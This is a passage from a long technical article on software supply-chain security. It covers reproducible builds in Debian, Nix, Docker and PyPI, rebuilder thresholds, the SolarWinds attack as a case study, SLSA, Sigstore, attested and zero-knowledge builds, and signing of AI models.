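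Levsen, who has worked on the effort since 2014, reported in May 2026 that contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, about one a day for twelve years, and had another 262 patches waiting. Levsen's slides also give a total of 47,362 bugs over the same period, or about 11 a day, which seems to include packages that failed to build at all. Debian's developers passed most of the reproducibility fixes on to the software's original developers, so other systems benefited without repeating the work. Levsen now lists 38 participating projects, including Arch Linux, Fedora, FreeBSD, NixOS and GNU Guix. Debian has since moved on to checking the packages it actually distributes, using a tool called rebuilderd.

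### Nix packages and Docker images

Making a build reproducible is easier when the build system tightly controls its inputs from the start. Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, treats a build as a mathematical function, and Guix follows the same model. In *Lila*, Malka and Engelen (2026) explain that each package has a recipe that names every input and is identified by a hash. Nix also runs the build in isolation, so the build cannot use a library on the machine that the recipe doesn't name.

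In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested how well this works. They ran 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, from 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the files that the Nix project had originally published. Except for a drop in 2020, between 69 and 91 percent of the packages in each snapshot matched the originals, and the share trended upward, ending above 90 percent. More than 99 percent could at least be compiled again. The comparison was demanding because the new builds ran years later on different machines.

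The 2020 slump shows how much reproducibility can depend on a single tool. An update to pip, which installs Python packages, changed how it compiled them, and the share of reproducible Python packages fell to 6 percent in the June 2020 snapshot. By April 2023 it was 98 percent. The share for packages written in Haskell, another programming language, stayed at around 60 percent throughout. Haskell's compiler gained an option to address a long-standing cause of unreproducible builds only after the study period.

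Many of the fixes, like the faults, were accidental. The researchers examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, and 93 of them did not mention reproducibility. Most were routine updates. The 15 changes that fixed the most packages were more often deliberate. Dates remained a problem even though Nix sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, and appeared in 14.8 percent of the packages the researchers analysed whose builds differed.

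Results for Docker are far worse. Docker packs a program with the libraries and settings it needs into an image that runs on many machines, and a file called a Dockerfile lists the steps for making one. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,123 with a Dockerfile that still worked. Building each of these twice with the same tools gave identical images in only 30 cases, or 2.7 percent. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical. The other 78.7 percent still differed, often because the images contained leftover logs and caches.

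The test was easy because both builds ran on the same platform. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) ran a harder one in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, rebuilding images that projects had made in 2023. None of the rebuilt images had its original hash, and only four contained all the same files. Of 5,298 builds that had once succeeded, 28 percent now failed.

Much of the difficulty comes from Dockerfiles, the recipes for building images. A typical Dockerfile names a library without specifying a version, so the build installs whatever version is current that day. In half of the images the researchers could compare, at least 22.6 percent of the packages had changed version. Such a rebuild fails the definition's first requirement because its inputs have changed. Solarin makes a three-line Dockerfile reproducible with a few small edits, including naming exact versions and using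 SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. But Malka and colleagues found that following the usual advice on writing Dockerfiles explained little of the variation between images, so that advice alone may not be enough to make a build reproducible.

Storage as well as design contributed to the Nix result. For each test, the researchers fetched the original inputs from the Nix project's own archive, while a Docker rebuild had to collect them again from wherever they were. A team that wants to repeat its builds years later therefore has to keep the inputs as well as list them. Even then, 9.4 percent of the packages in the latest Nix snapshot did not match, because a compiler with fixed inputs can still write its output in a random order.

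## Independent rebuilding and Debian's 2026 rule

A reproducible build protects users only if someone other than the publisher repeats it and users or their suppliers refuse files that fail the check. For years Debian had neither independent rebuilds of the files it distributed nor a rule for rejecting mismatches. More than nine in ten packages in Debian 9 passed the double-build tests, but those tests did not check the files that users downloaded. Contributors set up a service to rebuild the distributed files in the second half of 2024, and in May 2026 Debian started holding some packages back when the rebuilt file did not match.

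### How reproduce.debian.net checks a package

Debian's developers upload source code, Debian's servers compile it, and users download the results from a public archive. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, repeats the compilation. It runs rebuilderd, a server program that monitors a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce them, according to Reproducible Builds. The developer kpcyrd began writing rebuilderd in 2019. People also run it for Arch Linux and Fedora.

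If tally were a Debian package, the check that Levsen describes would go like this:

1. rebuilderd finds a new version of tally in the archive and fetches the published package, along with the .buildinfo file that Debian's server wrote when it compiled the program.
2. A tool called debrebuild reads the .buildinfo file to find out which package versions the build used.
3. Two more tools, debootsnap and mmdebstrap, install those versions into an empty system, even if Debian has replaced them since.
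4. A fourth tool, sbuild, compiles tally's source code inside that system, isolated from the rest of the machine.
5. rebuilderd compares the new package with the published one bit for bit and marks it good or bad. For a bad one, developers can read diffoscope's list of the differences.

The .buildinfo file comes from the server under test, so an intruder there could falsify its list of packages. That wouldn't help the intruder much, because the rebuilder installs only packages that Debian has published. A false list can't bring in the intruder's code unless one of those packages already contains it, and a list that is merely wrong will usually cause a mismatch.

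Users can see the results for their own computers with the program debian-repro-status. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 installed packages had no matching rebuild.

### Stress tests and shipped files

Debian's older service, tests.reproducible-builds.org, stress-tests packages by building them twice under varied conditions. Suppose an intruder on Debian's build server adds to tally the instruction that sends away users' text files. The stress test compiles tally's clean source twice, gets two identical clean files and reports success without comparing them with the tampered file. Reproducible Builds (2026) therefore calls rebuilding the official files the only way the technique can reveal a compromised build system.

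Reproducing the shipped file is technically easier than passing the stress test, because the rebuilder copies the original conditions instead of varying them, so more packages pass. In May 2026 reproduce.debian.net matched 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors (amd64) in forky, the next Debian release. A June count by Reproducible Builds put the stress test's pass rate for the same release and processor at 95.4 percent. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team concedes that some people call reproducing the shipped file easy, but argues that it is the check that matters to users because it concerns the files they run.

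A rebuild can match the released package soon after release but differ later. In May 2026 a developer called cen noticed that Arch Linux's rebuilder rated the search tool grep as reproducible, although cen's own rebuild differed. The build fetched translations from a remote site, so its result depended on when it ran. cen suggested rebuilding good packages again at increasing intervals. In the discussion, *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026), kpcyrd replied that confirmations made right after release still protect the people who install the package, and that a later mismatch matters only to someone who wants to prove the match afterwards, such as an auditor, and cen agreed.

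The distinction is sound, but investigators often arrive late. FireEye found SUNBURST almost nine months after the first backdoored build. After such a delay, a build may no longer be reproducible. A study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, retested 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. According to the study's abstract, which Reproducible Builds (2026) reprinted in July, the researchers could still build 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those came out identical. About 78 percent of the original confirmations could therefore be repeated. Missing dependencies caused three quarters of the failed builds.

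### The rule for Debian's testing branch

New package versions enter Debian through a branch called unstable. If they pass certain checks, migration software moves them to testing, the branch that becomes the next stable release. Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* on 10 May 2026 that reproducibility had become one of those checks. Since 9 May, the software has blocked new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce. It also blocks new versions of packages already in testing if the site could reproduce the earlier version but can't reproduce the new one.

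Gevers wrote that Debian "must ship reproducible packages", but the rule does not yet require this of every package. According to Levsen's slides, packages that were already unreproducible can stay. The release team does not treat unreproducibility as a bug serious enough to delay a release, and it doesn't remove packages for it. Maintainers can also request an exception by filing a report explaining why they can't fix the problem. In May the team was exempting the small packages that make up Debian's installer, and it can ignore results for particular processor types. On amd64 alone, 512 of forky's source packages still failed in May, so forky will probably ship with a few hundred unreproducible packages. Levsen proposes a target of zero for the following release.

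Debian's policy has recommended reproducible packages since 2017, and Levsen argues that reaching 100 percent is a political decision, not a technical one. Someone still has to fix each package, but he has a point, because finished patches can go unapplied. In May, contributor Vagrant Cascadian uploaded fixes for several packages whose patches had waited more than a year. Now, if a maintainer ignores such a patch for a new package, the package can't enter the next release without an exception.

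Levsen's figures from 9 May 2026 show how much the rates differ between parts of Debian. The last column covers packages that are the same for every processor, such as documentation and Python programs.

| Part of Debian | Reproduced, amd64 | Reproduced, any processor |
|---|---|---|
| unstable | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| forky (testing) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie (current stable release) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
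| trixie, proposed updates | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| trixie, newer versions of selected packages | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| trixie, security updates | 82.7% | 82.9% |

Among the other processor types in forky, three common ones had rates between 97.0 and 97.7 percent. The rates were only 91.1 percent for ppc64el, which IBM servers use, and 91.6 percent for riscv64, a newer open design. These two rates are probably lower because the service had not yet rebuilt everything for the slower platforms, not because the packages are worse. On ppc64el, 531 source packages had failed, hardly more than the 523 on i386, where the rate was 97.0 percent.

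The stable release lags because most repairs go into new versions, and Debian changes a published release as little as possible. The release's reproducibility rate on amd64 has even fallen from the 96.5 percent Levsen reported in July 2025. Some of its packages may have aged the way grep did.

The low rate for security updates is more worrying because users install these updates quickly and often automatically, which makes them useful to an attacker. The May rule does not cover them, since security fixes for the stable release reach users without passing through testing. A few repairs could raise the rate a lot, because the number of packages is small: 15 failing source packages on amd64 were enough to bring it down to 82.7 percent.

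Progress after May came mainly in individual components. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), in June Debian's installer package became reproducible for the first time, and every package in the basic container image of Debian unstable matched when rebuilt.

### What an outside rebuild of Orion would have shown

Suppose that SolarWinds had given an outside firm access to Orion's repository in 2019, and that the two had removed the harmless differences between their builds. The firm would have compiled each release on its own machines and compared the libraries. In October 2019 one library would not have matched, because SolarWinds' version contained the attackers' empty test class, which was not in the source. Anyone who investigated would have had more than five months to find the intruders before they compiled the first working backdoor on 24 March 2020. Even if nobody had investigated,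 the March library would have differed by almost 4,000 lines, and diffoscope would have shown a class called OrionImprovementBusinessLayer that was not in the repository.

Dietrich and White (2026) make the same general point in *No Snake Oil*. An independent build reveals tampering by an attacker who controls the original build, because the two builds produce different files. Restoring the source file and delaying the backdoor would not have helped the SolarWinds attackers, since neither precaution changes the bytes of the library.

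The result depends entirely on what the rebuilder shares with SolarWinds:

| How the second build is done | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| On the firm's own machine, from the repository | Mismatch, with the added code visible |
| On SolarWinds' build server | Match, because SUNSPOT swaps the file both times |
| On a new machine copied from the build server's disk | Match, because the copy includes SUNSPOT |
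| On the firm's own machine, from the server's source folder during a build | Match, because the folder contains the altered file |
| On the firm's own machine, from a repository the attackers have changed | Match, because both builds start from bad source |

Only the first arrangement detects the attack, and it would still miss a backdoor in a compiler that both sides used. The others would have been worse than no rebuild, because SolarWinds could have cited the matching hashes as evidence that the release was clean.

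Muto and Suzaki argue, in a paper whose abstract Reproducible Builds reprinted, that rebuilding can repeat a compromised build unnoticed because it does not verify which tools and inputs the original build used. They propose recording the files that a build reads while it runs. Such a record would have contained the hash of the altered InventoryManager.cs, which SolarWinds could have checked against the repository's copy. But SUNSPOT had full control of the server, so the recording would have had to happen somewhere it could not reach.

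Debian's rebuilders start from Debian's source packages, so they would not detect code that someone had slipped into one of them. According to a project report that longform.social reposted, a newer service called debaudit checks whether each source package is faithful to its origin.

Anyone can rebuild a Debian package, but only a firm that SolarWinds had chosen could have rebuilt Orion, because its source code was secret.

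### How many rebuilders have to agree

A user who relies on one rebuilder has moved their trust from Debian's servers to that rebuilder. Levsen, who presents reproduce.debian.net at Debian's conferences, asks his listeners whether they really want to put all their trust in him. The usual solution is to have *n* rebuilders and install a package only if at least *k* of them confirm it.

kpcyrd (2025), in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, introduced an experimental tool that does this on Debian. The user picks the rebuilders and the threshold. Before each installation, repro-threshold asks the rebuilders for signed statements that they obtained the same file, and stops if too few have done so. In a demonstration from June 2026 it consulted two rebuilders. An installation succeeds only if everything the package depends on passes as well, which makes the policy much stricter than the rate for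 single packages suggests. If Levsen's figures for security updates still hold, a user who applied it to the stable release would also have to go without about one security update in six.

The benefit of a threshold can be worked out. Suppose that an attacker controls Debian's build server and has a probability *p* of also controlling any given rebuilder. If the rebuilders fail independently, the probability that at least *k* of *n* confirm the bad file is

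`P = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)`

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* rebuilders out of *n*. For *p* = 5 percent and a threshold of three out of five, this gives 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 860.

The table shows results with and without a 1 percent chance that one event compromises all the rebuilders at once, such as a backdoor in the software they all run. The last column gives the chance that a good package is held up if each honest rebuilder is offline or fails 5 percent of the time.

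| Rule | Bad file accepted, independent failures | Bad file accepted, with a 1% shared failure | Good file held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 23% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Going from three confirmations to five makes the attack thousands of times less likely if the rebuilders are independent. With the shared failure, the change barely reduces the risk, because the attacker needs only that one event, yet it leaves almost a quarter of good packages stuck. Adding rebuilders without raising the threshold increases the risk, because the attacker has more rebuilders to choose from. Requiring two confirmations from two rebuilders would let a bad file through 0.25 percent of the time, and requiring two from five would do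 so nine times as often.

The documentation in docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* says users have to trust that not enough of their chosen rebuilders will collude to defeat the threshold. Participants at a 2016 meeting, whose notes are in Reproducible Builds' *User policies*, assumed a default threshold of half the rebuilders but thought that two or three might be enough. They noted that the right number depends on how much a user doubts the rebuilders' independence, and that a higher number means a longer wait for every update.

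There are few rebuilders. In May 2026 Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian (up from about three a year earlier), around five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. All of them run rebuilderd, and the Debian ones rely on the same .buildinfo files and the same older packages. A flaw in any of these could affect every confirmation, so five confirmations are weaker evidence than the middle column of the table suggests. Levsen mentioned a second rebuilding program by another developer in 2025 and welcomed the variety. He also wants to publish and compare the results through transparency logs, which are public lists that let users detect whether they are being shown different records.

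Others try to separate the operators instead. The developers of DevGuard, a security tool, build its container images both on GitHub and on a platform for the German government, and compare the hashes. IzzyOnDroid, another catalogue of Android apps, added an independent builder in June 2026, when it had reproducible builds for two thirds of its apps. Neo Store, an app for installing from such catalogues, now has a setting that restricts it to reproducible apps. For most people, a setting like this, or a rule like Debian's that needs no action from them, is more realistic than choosing rebuilders and thresholds themselves.

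### The case that users do not need this

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher then at Google, argued in a 2020 blog post that users don't need reproducible builds. Users who trust the vendor can run the vendor's file. A matching hash does little for users who don't, because a dishonest vendor can disguise a deliberate flaw in the source code as an honest mistake and still build the program reproducibly. Anyone who can compile the source could also run that copy instead of the vendor's.

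Ormandy is right about dishonest vendors, as Levsen concedes in his slides. But neither of Ormandy's cases covers SolarWinds. The company was honest and its source code was clean, so its customers had good reason to trust it, yet they still received a backdoor. A rebuild tests whether the vendor's build server can be trusted as much as the vendor.

Running one's own build is a good solution for the few people who would do it, but it relies on one machine, which an attacker could also have compromised. If the user compares that build with the distributed file, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way to escape notice. A single outside rebuilder who publishes a mismatch can also warn everyone else who downloaded the file. Ormandy's argument is therefore strong against asking each user to rebuild software, but weak against having distributors or specialists do it.

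### Packages that authors build themselves

Debian can enforce its rule because it compiles packages on its own servers and keeps a .buildinfo file for each one. Most programming languages distribute packages differently. On PyPI, Python's public package registry, authors compile their packages wherever they like and upload the finished files, and the registry has no authoritative record of how they did it.

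PyPI matters especially to AI developers because they write most of their training code in Python. Dietrich and White mention Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package. Attackers hijacked its automated build process and inserted a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. As with Orion, the published files contained code its developers had not intended to ship.

To see whether outsiders could detect such changes, Dietrich and White took 12,180 releases of popular Python packages and left out those with compiled components, which are harder to rebuild. They tried to rebuild the remaining 10,449 with two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. The macaron tool built 68.0 percent of them and oss-rebuild built 56.5 percent. Only 15.4 percent of macaron's results and 19.1 percent of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published files.

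At these rates, a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering. An engineer who investigated every mismatch would spend nearly all their time on harmless differences and might soon stop looking, which Dietrich and White call alert fatigue. Many of the differences are trivial, such as the version number of the packaging tool. Python packages also include a file that lists the hashes of the package's other files, so any small change to one of them appears twice.

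Their solution, a program called daleq4py, turns each package into a list of facts about its files, applies written rules to remove differences the authors consider harmless, and compares what remains. For example, it ignores comments and formatting in Python files. For the releases where the source code demonstrably matched, it accepted 60.2 percent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 percent of oss-rebuild's as equivalent. That is a large improvement, but the accepted rebuilds make up only 34 and 42 percent of the releases the authors started with.

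The program doesn't use the plain hash comparison that Reproducible Builds' contributors had insisted on, so its users must trust its rules. Dietrich and White answer that the rules remove only information that can't affect a package's behaviour, and that the program records each rule it applies so that others can check. They acknowledge that people reviewed the rules by hand and no machine has proved them correct. Manual review seems good enough for deciding which mismatches an engineer should look at first. It's a weaker basis for installing packages automatically, because an attacker can read the rules and look for a change that the rules would remove.

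Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the harder problem is often finding out what to rebuild. They examined 34,005 packages from PyPI and the main registries for Rust, JavaScript and Ruby, using only publicly available information. When they built each package twice, between 93 and 100 percent of the pairs were identical, depending on the registry, but many builds did not match the published file.

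The next table covers packages without a signed record of their origin. Solarin and colleagues counted a package as verified even if it differed in archive details such as dates, or in a fixed list of files and fields that don't run.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that verified |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% |
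| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% |

An outsider could verify only about 27 percent of the npm packages tried. The true share across npm is lower, because the researchers excluded packages that did not link to public source code. Rust does best partly because its packages usually record the exact source version they came from.

Most failures came from missing information. For instance, tidesurf's author built the package with version 3.2.3 of a tool called Cython, but the source didn't specify that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different code. In other cases, the author's automated release process had edited the source or generated extra files before packaging. Together these made up 61 percent of the causes the researchers identified. Dietrich and White found a similar case in freezegun, a testing tool. The published record for version 1.5.2 pointed to the source as it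 stood just before the author changed the version number, so the rebuild produced version 1.5.1.

Packages with signed records of origin were verified far more often, but the records themselves contributed little. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without consulting the records, the overall verification rate dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish such records mostly have more orderly release processes to begin with. Repeating the package author's whole release process also helped little, improving the result for only 5 of 210 packages.

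Solarin and colleagues recommend that the services where authors build their packages record the tool versions and every change to the source, and attach this record to the package. Debian's servers already record much of this in the .buildinfo file. An author who hasn't kept this information can't easily supply it later, and without it an outsider has to guess the inputs, even if the build is perfectly repeatable.

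## What signatures and provenance records prove

The backdoored Orion library had a valid SolarWinds signature. A signature shows who released a file, but not how they made it. Rebuilding the file from its source code would show that, but many published packages come out different when outsiders rebuild them, and nobody outside SolarWinds could have rebuilt Orion.

Several easier measures don't require a second build. The publisher can attach a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs, tools and machine produced the artifact, and the user can check this record instead of rebuilding the artifact. But an attacker who controls the build server may also control what goes into the record.

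### SLSA's build levels

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification lists the points at which someone can interfere with software and gives a real case for each. Intruders broke into the PHP programming language's own code server and added malicious changes to its source code. In the Codecov attack, attackers used leaked login details to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from. SolarWinds is the specification's example of an attack on the build process.

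The SLSA specification grades builds by how well they resist tampering. Its first level mainly prevents mistakes, the second deals with tampering after the build, and the third with tampering during it.

| Level | What it requires | What an intruder on a build machine can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Alter the program and write any record |
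| 2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the record | Alter the program, and perhaps forge the record too |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Little, without a serious flaw in the service or an administrator's access to it |

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attack very similar to SUNSPOT. An adversary starts a build that stays on the machine, waits for another build and swaps that build's source files. The provenance record for the second build still lists the genuine files. Level 3 requires the build service to prevent this, for example by running each build in a new virtual machine started from a clean image. SUNSPOT needed to stay on one server and watch for MsBuild.exe, so a fresh machine for every build would have removed it.

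The attackers would then have had to compromise the clean image or the service that starts the machines, which may have been within their reach after months inside SolarWinds' development systems. SLSA's claim that its framework could have prevented attacks like this one is too strong. Its entry on SolarWinds makes the more modest claim that higher levels make the attack more difficult. The specification relies on controls such as two-person approval and audit logs to guard against a corrupt administrator of the build service, and users have to decide whether they trust those controls.

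SolarWinds has since measured its own builds against SLSA. It reported meeting many requirements of level 4, the top level in an older version of SLSA, with some gaps remaining.

A package's SLSA level doesn't take into account the levels of its dependencies, so a level 3 program can include a library that has no provenance record. SLSA also doesn't address publishers who write malicious software on purpose.

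### What an in-toto record contains

SLSA recommends writing its records in a format called in-toto. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, explain that an in-toto statement identifies one or more artifacts by hash, gives the type of claim, and then makes the claim. For tally, the main entries might look like this:

```
artifact:      tally 1.0, SHA-256 5d0c...
claim type:    build provenance
requested:     official tally repository, main branch
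source used:   commit a1b2c3...
dependencies:  C library, SHA-256 9a8e...
built by:      the publisher's build service
```

The hash ties the record to one exact file, so nobody can attach the record to a different one. The record also lists what the developer requested, such as the main branch, separately from the fixed commit that the service fetched, because the branch may contain different code tomorrow. Test results and code reviews can use the same format, and a file can collect several of these statements over time.

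A provenance record is useful only if someone compares it with what it should contain. Suppose an intruder with a stolen developer account has the service build tally from an altered copy of the repository. The service accurately records the copy's address, so a user's software rejects the file if it expects the official address. The library that SUNSPOT backdoored would have passed this check, because an ordinary record would have listed the right repository and commit alongside the library's hash.

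### Sigstore and its public log

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, avoids this by not keeping keys for long. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how a developer uses it:

1. The developer's computer creates a pair of keys for a single signature.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and typically expires after ten minutes.
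3. The developer signs the file's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
4. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry, and the developer publishes the proof with the file. The developer no longer needs the private key.

Rekor can prove that an entry is in its log because it keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is included, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each step, and the user recomputes the root. For a billion entries this takes about 30 hashes. If anyone changes an old entry, the root changes.

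Sigstore borrowed the idea of a public log from the web. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of such certificates. The logs let a website's owner find false certificates, though they do not stop anyone from issuing them. Sigstore's log likewise lets developers notice signatures they never made, so an attacker who takes over a developer's account cannot sign a malicious file without leaving public evidence.

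An attacker on the build server leaves no unexpected entry in the signature log, because the publisher signs each release as usual. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore's creation to the SolarWinds attack, but Sigstore would not have detected that attack, because SolarWinds intended to sign the releases and all its customers received the same files.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative to keys that can leak, and wrongly cites SolarWinds as an example of such a leak. The SolarWinds attackers never needed the key, so a ten-minute certificate would have made no difference.

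### Building inside a protected machine

Kettle, the build tool that Arko and Asad describe, protects the build from whoever controls the server. Some AMD and Intel processors can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory, which even the server's own operating system can't read or secretly change. The processor can also issue a remote attestation, a signed report that identifies the virtual machine's software using a hash of everything loaded at startup, called its measurement. The signing key stays inside the processor.

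If tally's publisher used Kettle, a build would go like this:

1. The server starts a new protected machine from Kettle's standard image, and the processor measures the image.
2. Kettle fetches the requested commit and the dependencies. It compares their hashes with a list that the developer fixed beforehand and stops if any of them differ.
3. The compiler runs as usual. Kettle hashes the result and writes an in-toto record of the inputs and outputs.
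4. Kettle hashes the record and asks the processor to put that hash into its signed report, along with a random number chosen by the person who requested the build. The number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

The user checks that a genuine processor signed the report, that the measurement belongs to a known version of Kettle, and that the record and the program have the expected hashes. This takes one signature check and a few comparisons, and tally doesn't have to be reproducible.

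SUNSPOT could not have reached into such a machine from the server's operating system, and adding it to the image would have changed the measurement. But the user has to know the correct measurement, and Kettle relies on reproducible builds for that. Its developers publish the image's source and build instructions so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate the measurement. One reproducible image can then support the builds of many programs that are not reproducible themselves.

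Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software for protected machines. Only 27 provided both source code and something to compare a rebuild with. The researchers reproduced the measurement of ten, including three that required unpublished information from the developers. For the rest, a user can confirm that a processor is running a particular program but can't tell which source code it came from. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

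Someone with physical access to a protected machine can also attack its processor or the connection to memory, and Arko and Asad expect researchers to keep finding flaws in the processors' own software. The build scripts run in the same protected machine as the program that writes the record, so a malicious script might interfere with that program. Arko and Asad discuss an earlier design that separates the two with a sandbox, and they plan to add a sandbox to Kettle.

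The Kettle paper already claims SLSA level 3, partly because Kettle's control program runs in a separate machine. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description, where Kettle writes the provenance record inside the machine that runs the build. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which develops Kettle, and the paper reports no tests of Kettle's speed or resistance to attack.

Kettle can also keep source code secret from the server's owner. The developer checks the attestation before sending the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses attested builds for companies that also want to keep the finished program private. The published report contains hashes of the source and the build settings, and a measurement of the finished program. An outsider learns from it that source code with a certain hash produced the program,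 which helps if someone they trust has read that code.

### Proving a compilation mathematically

With Kettle, users have to trust AMD or Intel. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, replace the special processor with a mathematical proof. They run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple processor and records every instruction and every use of memory. The machine turns this record into a large system of equations that has a solution only if each step followed the rules. It then produces a proof that a solution exists. (The name comes from an option to hide the inputs, which Ron and Monperrus don't need because the source is public.)

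The publisher releases a receipt that contains the proof, the hash of the source and the compiled code. The user hashes the source, compares the result with the hash in the receipt, and checks that the proof belongs to the agreed compiler. If SUNSPOT had swapped the source file, the receipt would have contained the hash of the altered file, which would not have matched the hash of the source in the repository. An intruder on the build server could prevent the publisher from producing a proof, but could not forge one unless the mathematics or the virtual machine had a flaw. These checks would not detect a backdoor in the agreed compiler.

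Ron and Monperrus tested the method on 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 source files from OpenSSL and libsodium, two cryptography libraries. It worked for all of them, and verification failed whenever the researchers tampered with the source, the compiler or the output.

However, the method is extremely slow. The median random program took 0.009 seconds to compile without a proof and 79 seconds with one, about 8,600 times as long. Checking the proof took 50 seconds, long enough to recompile the program more than 5,000 times. For programs this small, verification was therefore slower than repeating the work, although Ron and Monperrus present it as quicker.

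Larger programs could change that, because the time needed to check a proof hardly grows with the size of the program, although the time needed to produce one does. The slowest compilation took 979 seconds with a proof, while none took more than 0.07 seconds without one. At that ratio, a build that normally takes a minute would need about ten days. The tests also used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, and produced only assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, rather than finished programs. The method is a demonstration for now. Other researchers have proposed similar proofs for training large models, but that involves far more computation than compiling a C file.

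### How developers sign a model

AI developers have begun with signatures, the simplest of these measures. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that people who download models from public hubs have little protection against substituted files, and that attackers already exploit this. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular hub, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. Other attackers have imitated well-known organisations. Hubs can't prevent all of this, so Meiklejohn and colleagues want to make it detectable. Publishers would sign every version of a model through Sigstore and watch its log for entries they did not make.

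Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer have released a model-signing tool through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model needs a special tool because it consists of several files, some very large. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another. The tool therefore signs a single list of all the files, called a manifest.

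Suppose that a model has four weight files of 3.5 gigabytes each, a settings file, and a file that defines how to divide text into pieces. The publisher and the user would go through these steps:

1. The tool cuts each weight file into pieces of up to one gigabyte, here called C1 to C4. It hashes every piece and then hashes the four results together: `file hash = H(H(C1) + H(C2) + H(C3) + H(C4))`, where H is the hash function and + means placing one hash after another. Several processors can work on the pieces at once.
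2. It hashes the two small files whole and writes all six names and hashes into an in-toto statement.
3. The publisher signs the statement, either through Sigstore or with a conventional key. The tool saves the signature in a separate file next to the model.
4. The user's copy of the tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files in the same way, and accepts the model only if every hash matches.

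Signing appears practical even for large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested it on a machine with 128 virtual processors, where hashing and signing the 14 gigabytes of gemma-2b, a small Google model, took 1.4 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, took 32 minutes. Almost all of that time went to hashing, and the signature added only about half a second.

The time needed to hash a model's files is negligible for a publisher, who signs each version once. Users have to hash the files again at every check. CoSAI recommends checking them after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. With the largest models, an operator in a hurry might skip the second check.

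### What a signed model leaves open

Google says in its announcement that signing lets users confirm they have exactly the model its developers created, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. SolarWinds' customers made the same assumption about the company's build server. If an intruder alters the weights or the data during training, the developer unknowingly signs the compromised model.

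CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could change the weights between the end of training and publication. Signing at both points would reveal the change. But developers often quantize a model in between, which legitimately changes every weight file, so they also have to sign a record of that step.

Developers can also sign other claims, such as that they trained a model on a certain dataset or that it reached a certain test score. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide which signers to trust and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. This works well for a test score, which others can measure again. But a false claim about training data could go unnoticed for years, because outsiders seldom have the data or the computing power to repeat the training.

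Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their list of training data. A developer could later prove whether a particular document was on the list without revealing the rest. The fingerprint stops the developer from quietly revising the list, but doesn't show that the training run used exactly the listed data.

CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. That is true only for users who refuse unsigned models and know whose signature to expect. Even then, a compromised hub could offer them an older version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

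### Which hubs and developers sign

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a developer that routinely signs its models. In an account published by CoSAI, the company reports that it has used the new format to sign every NVIDIA model released in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA describes NGC as the first major hub to do this at scale.

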